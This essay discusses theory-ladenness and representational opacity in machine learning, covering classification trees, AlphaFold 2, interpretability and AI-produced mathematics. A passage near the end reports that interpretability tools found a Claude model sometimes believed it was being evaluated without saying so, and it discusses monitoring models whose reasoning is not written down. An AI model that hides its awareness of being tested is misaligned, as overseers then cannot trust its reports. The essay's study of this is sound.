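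In *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science*, Wolfgang Pietsch agrees that an entirely theory-free science is absurd. But he thinks it is more or less trivial to say that some theory is always involved, and asks what kind is needed. One of his examples is the classification tree. Suppose an online shop wants to predict who will buy a tent. The algorithm looks for the fact that best separates past buyers from other customers, such as whether they own walking boots. It divides the customers by that fact and repeats the search within each group, until it classifies every past customer correctly or runs out of facts. Nobody has to give it a hypothesis about why people buy tents.

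If the tree is to find causes and not coincidences, Pietsch says, the analyst must know or assume four things:

- The recorded facts include everything that might be relevant.
- Any relevant background conditions stay the same from case to case.
- The categories suit the question.
- There are enough cases to cover every relevant combination of facts.

He calls this *external* theory-ladenness because it concerns how the analyst frames the problem. *Internal* theory-ladenness would involve assumptions about the causal structure of the phenomenon, and he finds little of that here. He concludes the same about a form of regression that fits a new line around each point it predicts, so nobody has to choose the shape of the overall relationship in advance.

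These conditions are demanding. Thirty yes-or-no facts about each customer allow more than a billion combinations. Pietsch admits that analysts rarely have all the knowledge he lists. Recording more facts makes it more likely that the real cause is among them, but also increases the risk of chance matches, as with the microarray. Recording more cases reduces that risk.

As with the tree, CT reconstruction requires few assumptions about the inside of the thing being studied. The engineers need a lot of physics, but they don't have to guess where the tumour is. However, their physics also helps them work out whether they have enough readings to determine the image, just as the analyst with four cells could work out that she needed a diagonal. The shop has no comparable way to find out whether it has recorded every relevant fact about its customers.

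### Andrews' two cases

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, takes a harder line on machine learning and criticises the "theory-free ideal", the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. Theory here includes any knowledge of the field and any prior conception of the phenomenon. Andrews argues that machine learning, as a form of induction, always needs background assumptions. The "no free lunch" theorems support this mathematically. They show that no learning algorithm does better than the rest on average if every possible environment is equally likely, so an algorithm that works well must suit the regularities of the world it works in.

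Andrews also observes that people who apply machine learning often receive their data from others, who have already done much of the work of connecting it to the world. These analysts rely on other people's theory and may not know what it is.

Andrews' example of theory used openly and well is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids. The program compares the chain with related ones, because distant positions that tend to vary together may touch in the folded protein. The designers also wrote knowledge of chemical bonds into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. To judge the results, they needed protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment.

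The bad example comes from single-cell transcriptomics, in which biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in up to millions of cells. A popular workflow reduces these thousands of dimensions to a few tens, and then to two using t-SNE or UMAP. Researchers read the clusters in the resulting plot as groups of similar cells, and supporters of the workflow praise it as free from human bias. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. They first solved the direct problem, starting from this known source. The workflow then failed to solve the inverse problem, because its plot obscured the shape and showed groups that weren't there.

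Two cases can't establish that theory made the difference. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two will distort most shapes, regardless of the researchers' views on theory. But Chari and Pachter's advice supports Andrews. They recommend that researchers decide in advance which features they are looking for and state their assumptions about how to measure similarity between cells.

Andrews defines theory so broadly that nearly any informed decision counts, and Pietsch found this sort of argument too general. His own distinction is more informative about AlphaFold 2. The knowledge of bonds is internal theory, since it concerns the protein itself, but the designers left the network to learn from examples the rules by which a sequence determines a shape.

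## Deep neural networks and the limits of human understanding

The designers of AlphaFold 2 chose its measure of error, but training produced whatever internal parts the network uses to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Humphreys asked whether people can find out what such parts represent. He and Rafael Alvarado named the problem "representational opacity" in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), an article for a literary journal.

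According to the abstract, the phrase "big data" changed meaning in 2008, the year of Anderson's essay. It had referred to a problem and an opportunity for organisations with very large data sets, but came to mean a new economic and cultural order. Alvarado and Humphreys describe this order using the idea of a *datasphere*, the worldwide network of devices that collect, combine and use machine-readable data.

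The abstract also uses the term *thick mediation* without defining it. *The Datasphere*, a set of notes that quotes the article, comes closest to a definition. It classes speech, writing and the telephone as thin mediation, which goes from human to human, and the web as thick mediation, which goes from human to machine to human. For example, mediation is thin when a friend phones to recommend a film, and thick when a website recommends it after comparing one customer's viewing with that of thousands of others. The website's computer has formed some description of all these people's tastes, and perhaps nobody knows what the parts of the description stand for. This is presumably how the article connects thick mediation to representational opacity.

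### Three features in two units

Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. In a traditional analysis of brain scans, a psychiatrist helps choose what to measure, such as the thickness of the cortex. An analyst can instead train a network on the scans themselves. The network detects features by passing small grids of weights over each image. Training sets these weights, so the features may not match anything psychiatrists have a word for.

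In his 2020 chapter on automated science, Humphreys granted that people build the hardware, the software and the general design of a network, but wrote that the details of its internal representations are "constructed by the computer, not by humans". His 2021 chapter, "Epistemic Opacity and Epistemic Inaccessibility", calls these representations implicit and distributed. On Ratti's account, a representation is *implicit* if people must make some inference or transformation to find out what it refers to. With deep networks, people often don't know how to do this. A representation is *distributed* if each feature involves many units and each unit helps to represent many features. The pendulum equation, by contrast, is local because one symbol stands only for the length of the string.

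An invented network shows the difference. It has only two units but has to register three things that may appear in a photograph.

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Hat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An analyst can't tell from a reading of −0.5 in the first unit whether the photograph contains a boat or a hat. She needs the readings from both units and the table. For each feature, she multiplies the two readings by the feature's two numbers and adds the products. For readings of −0.5 and 0.87, the boat scores about 1, while the dog and the hat each score about −0.5. However, a photograph with all three features gives 0 and 0, just like a photograph with none of them, so the code works well only if the features rarely appear together.

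So anyone who has the table can read a distributed representation, but training doesn't produce a table. The analyst would have to discover the three patterns herself and work out what each one stands for. She might notice that one pattern appears whenever there is a boat, while another appears in photographs that have nothing in common that she can name. In a passage that Ratti quotes, Alvarado and Humphreys raise the possibility that some features match no familiar linguistic concept, and they ask whether some representations are "permanently unknowable".

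A feature can lack a name without being unknowable, because scientists coin new words all the time. Chemists had no word for isotopes until 1913. A feature would be permanently unknowable only if people could never learn to recognise it or describe it in any terms, perhaps because it depends on thousands of measurements at once. This may be true of some features, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove it of a particular one.

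Representational opacity differs from the opacity of the storm simulation, whose numbers all stand for things like pressures and wind speeds. Anyone could run the two-unit network with pencil and paper and still not know what its numbers mean. Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) makes the same point about real networks. Every weight is open to inspection, so the networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but people usually can't interpret the resulting formula in terms of what it is about. More time or a faster brain would let someone survey the storm simulation but wouldn't necessarily tell her what a network's numbers mean.

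### A cautious welcome

Humphreys called his 2020 chapter "Why Automated Science Should Be Cautiously Welcomed". *Introduction. Human Perspectives on the Quest for Knowledge*, by the volume's editors, Bertolaso and Sterpetti, says that he argued for a "moderately optimistic" view of what automated methods can do for scientific knowledge.

Humphreys's reason for welcoming this seems to be that computers may find things people would miss. Ratti quotes him as saying that a network's representations may refer to aspects of reality "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret". If that is right, a science that accepted only what people can interpret would leave those aspects out. It is also a good reason for caution, because people can't easily check a representation they can't interpret.

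Bertolaso and Sterpetti add that Humphreys drew parallels with scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly right about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. They don't spell out the parallels, but one is that physicists believe in electrons largely because theories that mention them predict well, and Cao and Yamins defend networks as models of the brain in much the same way. The usual objection to realism also applies here, since false theories such as Ptolemy's astronomy can predict well. Physicists can say what an electron is supposed to be, but realists about networks have the further difficulty that they may not know what the hidden features they believe in are.

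Ratti, however, calls Humphreys a pessimist. The charge depends on a notion of *epistemic control*, which requires scientists to be able to establish that a system responds to the standards of their field ("tracking") and to follow, in the field's own terms, how it works ("tracing"). Ratti takes Humphreys to argue that opacity undermines both.

The editors and Ratti can both be right, because people can gain knowledge while losing control over how it is produced. But Ratti goes too far in attributing to Humphreys a "total loss" of control. The sentences Ratti quotes contain a "perhaps" and an open question, and Humphreys also expected people to keep a share of the work in the near term.

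The philosopher Eric Schliesser reads Humphreys more optimistically. In a March 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber, he credits Humphreys with noticing, about thirty years ago, that early neural networks raised the same questions as Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity from a large number of random trials. A physicist might estimate how many neutrons get through a shield, for example, by simulating millions of random paths. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice. Schliesser concludes that inscrutability need not count against a method's usefulness, and that one can often treat it as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the effort of surveying the steps.

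The precedent is only partly reassuring. The physicist knows what a simulated path stands for, so her program is opaque in the same way as the storm simulation. The precedent shows that scientists can sensibly use a result without following every step, but not what they should do when they can't interpret the parts.

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), Schliesser also argues that reverse engineering works much less well on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, than on crashed planes. Plane crash investigators study the flight recorder and reassemble the wreckage to work out what went wrong. With a language model, investigators may establish that its output contributed to a disaster without being confident about which internal state caused that output. So even if opacity is no objection to using a network, it makes it harder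 to learn from the network's failures.

### Sorting tumours

Ratti's first objection to Humphreys is that opacity matters for some scientific goals but not others. The example is cancer genomics, where biologists explain a cancer by describing a mechanism, meaning the relevant parts and how they work together. To get a mechanism out of a network, they would have to match its components to entities such as genes and proteins, and the relations between its components to biological processes. In a 2021 paper, López-Rubio and Ratti argued that this can't be done, because the models that predict best are too large.

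Biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, though, and they don't need a mechanism for this. They can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. If the classes agree with the measurements, Ratti says, the biologists have all the control they need for that purpose.

Humphreys could reply with one of Ratti's own examples. Networks sometimes take *shortcuts*, such as labelling a scan as cancerous because of non-medical information in the image. Suppose a hospital treats most of the serious cases in its region and stamps its name on every scan. A network that responds to the stamp will agree well with the laboratory results until someone uses it at another hospital. Biologists can catch this by testing the network on scans from elsewhere, so Ratti is right that they aren't helpless. But they have to think of the right test, which is much easier if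 they know what the network responds to. Opacity therefore does some harm to classification, though probably less than it does to explanation.

Ratti's second objection is that people still define the problem, select the data and decide what counts as good performance. For a tumour detector, *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real tumours that it finds. Suppose one detector has a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, and another has the reverse. A common combined score, the F-measure, is 0.72 for both if it weights precision and recall equally. If it treats recall as twice as important, the first detector scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to raise a false alarm, because this can't be determined from the data.

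This is true, but Humphreys had already conceded most of it when he said that people build the hardware, software and architecture. The person who chooses the weighting still doesn't know what the detector's middle layers represent.

Molecular biologists have traditionally looked for mechanisms, but Ratti concedes that those who rely on neural networks may come to pursue prediction and classification instead, because networks are better at those tasks. This seems a stronger version of Humphreys' worry than the one Ratti rejects, because people would still choose the aims of research but would increasingly choose ones that machines can meet.

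### Using an opaque result as a clue

Duede thinks that philosophers have been pessimistic about opacity because they haven't looked at how scientists use networks. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, which is how they show it to be right. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, but chemists accept the structure for other reasons. According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, two cases from the scientific literature show that opaque networks can likewise lead scientists to breakthroughs that they can justify.

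Suppose a chemist trains a network to pick out molecules that might kill a certain bacterium, then tests the most promising ones in a dish. If the bacteria die, her experiment justifies the claim that the molecule kills them, regardless of what the network's layers represent.

Humphreys could accept this as a description of hybrid science at its best. But the approach works only where people have an independent test and time to carry it out. Before a typhoon arrives, residents of a coastal town have to decide whether to leave, and they can judge the forecast only by the forecaster's track record.

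Scientists may also have trouble understanding what they have discovered. In the abstract of *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2021), Boge warns of an "unprecedented gap between discovery and explanation". The gap could open when scientists explore data with unsupervised models, which look for patterns without labelled examples, and then have to form new concepts for what the models find. The chemist knew from the start that she was looking for dead bacteria, but if a network sorts a million galaxies into five groups, an astronomer has to work out what the galaxies in each group have in common before she can say what needs testing.

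### Do the middle layers represent anything?

Humphreys' term presupposes that networks contain representations, but some philosophers doubt that they do in any detailed way. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), Duede accepts that the input and output layers represent something, but finds no good reason to believe in general that the units and weights between them represent individual aspects of the thing being modelled. He compares networks to highly idealised models such as the lattice gas, in which a fluid consists of points on a grid. Physicists have used it to study large-scale flow, but anyone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about real fluids.

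Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is stricter. Scientists normally learn from a model by interpreting its parts and reasoning about them. With an off-the-shelf network, they only run the calculation and read off the answer, which Kieval thinks is too little to make the network a scientific representation. Designers can help by building theory into the network's structure. For example, a molecule's energy doesn't depend on its orientation, so a chemist could design a network that must give the same answer however she rotates the molecule.

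Duede says that opacity prevents anyone from directly settling whether the middle layers represent anything. If they represent nothing, it is misleading to call their contents permanently unknowable, because there is no hidden meaning to know. Duede doesn't claim to have shown that they represent nothing, so Humphreys could widen his claim and say that people often can't tell *whether* a part of a network represents something, let alone what.

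Experiments can help here. The analyst with the two-unit network could take a photograph without a boat, set the units to −0.5 and 0.87, and see whether the network reports a boat. Kieval accepts that such interventions can show which information a network uses, but points out that this explains the network and not necessarily the world. A meteorologist might learn that a network uses wind shear to forecast typhoons without learning how shear weakens a storm.

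### Translating activity into text

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside neural networks, and two leading teams have recently lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards practical problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that should produce benefits within about 18 months.

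Lindsey was more encouraging about translating a network's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a language model to turn a list of internal readings into a written description, and another copy to turn the description back into the readings. They reward the pair when the reconstructed readings are close to the originals.

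This doesn't directly reward true descriptions. With the two-unit network, the first copy could write "hat" for −0.5 and 0.87, and the second could turn "hat" back into −0.5 and 0.87. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the pattern stands for a boat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated and didn't say so. The team corroborated these findings with other methods.

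Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

These results count against the most pessimistic answer to Alvarado and Humphreys' question, since people can now interpret at least some representations that previously looked like mere lists of numbers. But language models are trained on human writing, so we would expect many of their features to match human concepts. There is less reason to expect this of a network trained on protein sequences or galaxies. A description in words may also miss the very features that worried Alvarado and Humphreys.

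### The mathematicians' declaration

Mathematicians face a related problem with results that needn't be opaque. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign, and Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reported more than 7,000 signatures a week later.

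The medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems. As the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *25 Fields Medallists Issue a Joint Warning* (2026), they regard solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they had usually found a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it. AI companies treat the number of solved problems as a benchmark, and the medallists fear that a rapid supply of answers will damage the conditions in which ideas develop. Tao had made a similar point in February, when he compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops you at your destination and makes you miss the benefits of the journey.

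Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. It may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces, which Nguyen doesn't think is necessarily a bad thing.

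The symbols in a proof have definite meanings, and a computer can check every step. A mathematician can therefore know that a theorem is true and what each line means without seeing why anyone would have thought of it or what else it might be useful for. Even if interpretability researchers completely solved the problem of representational opacity, this kind of understanding would still take work.

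How much that matters depends on whether people or computers will use the theorem. The medallists say an idea from an AI won't really come alive unless mathematicians develop it and connect it to the rest of their subject. That is plausible in Humphreys' hybrid scenario, where people have to build on the result. In his automated scenario, another computer could use the theorem to prove the next one, and the medallists would need to argue that mathematics is worth less when nobody understands it.
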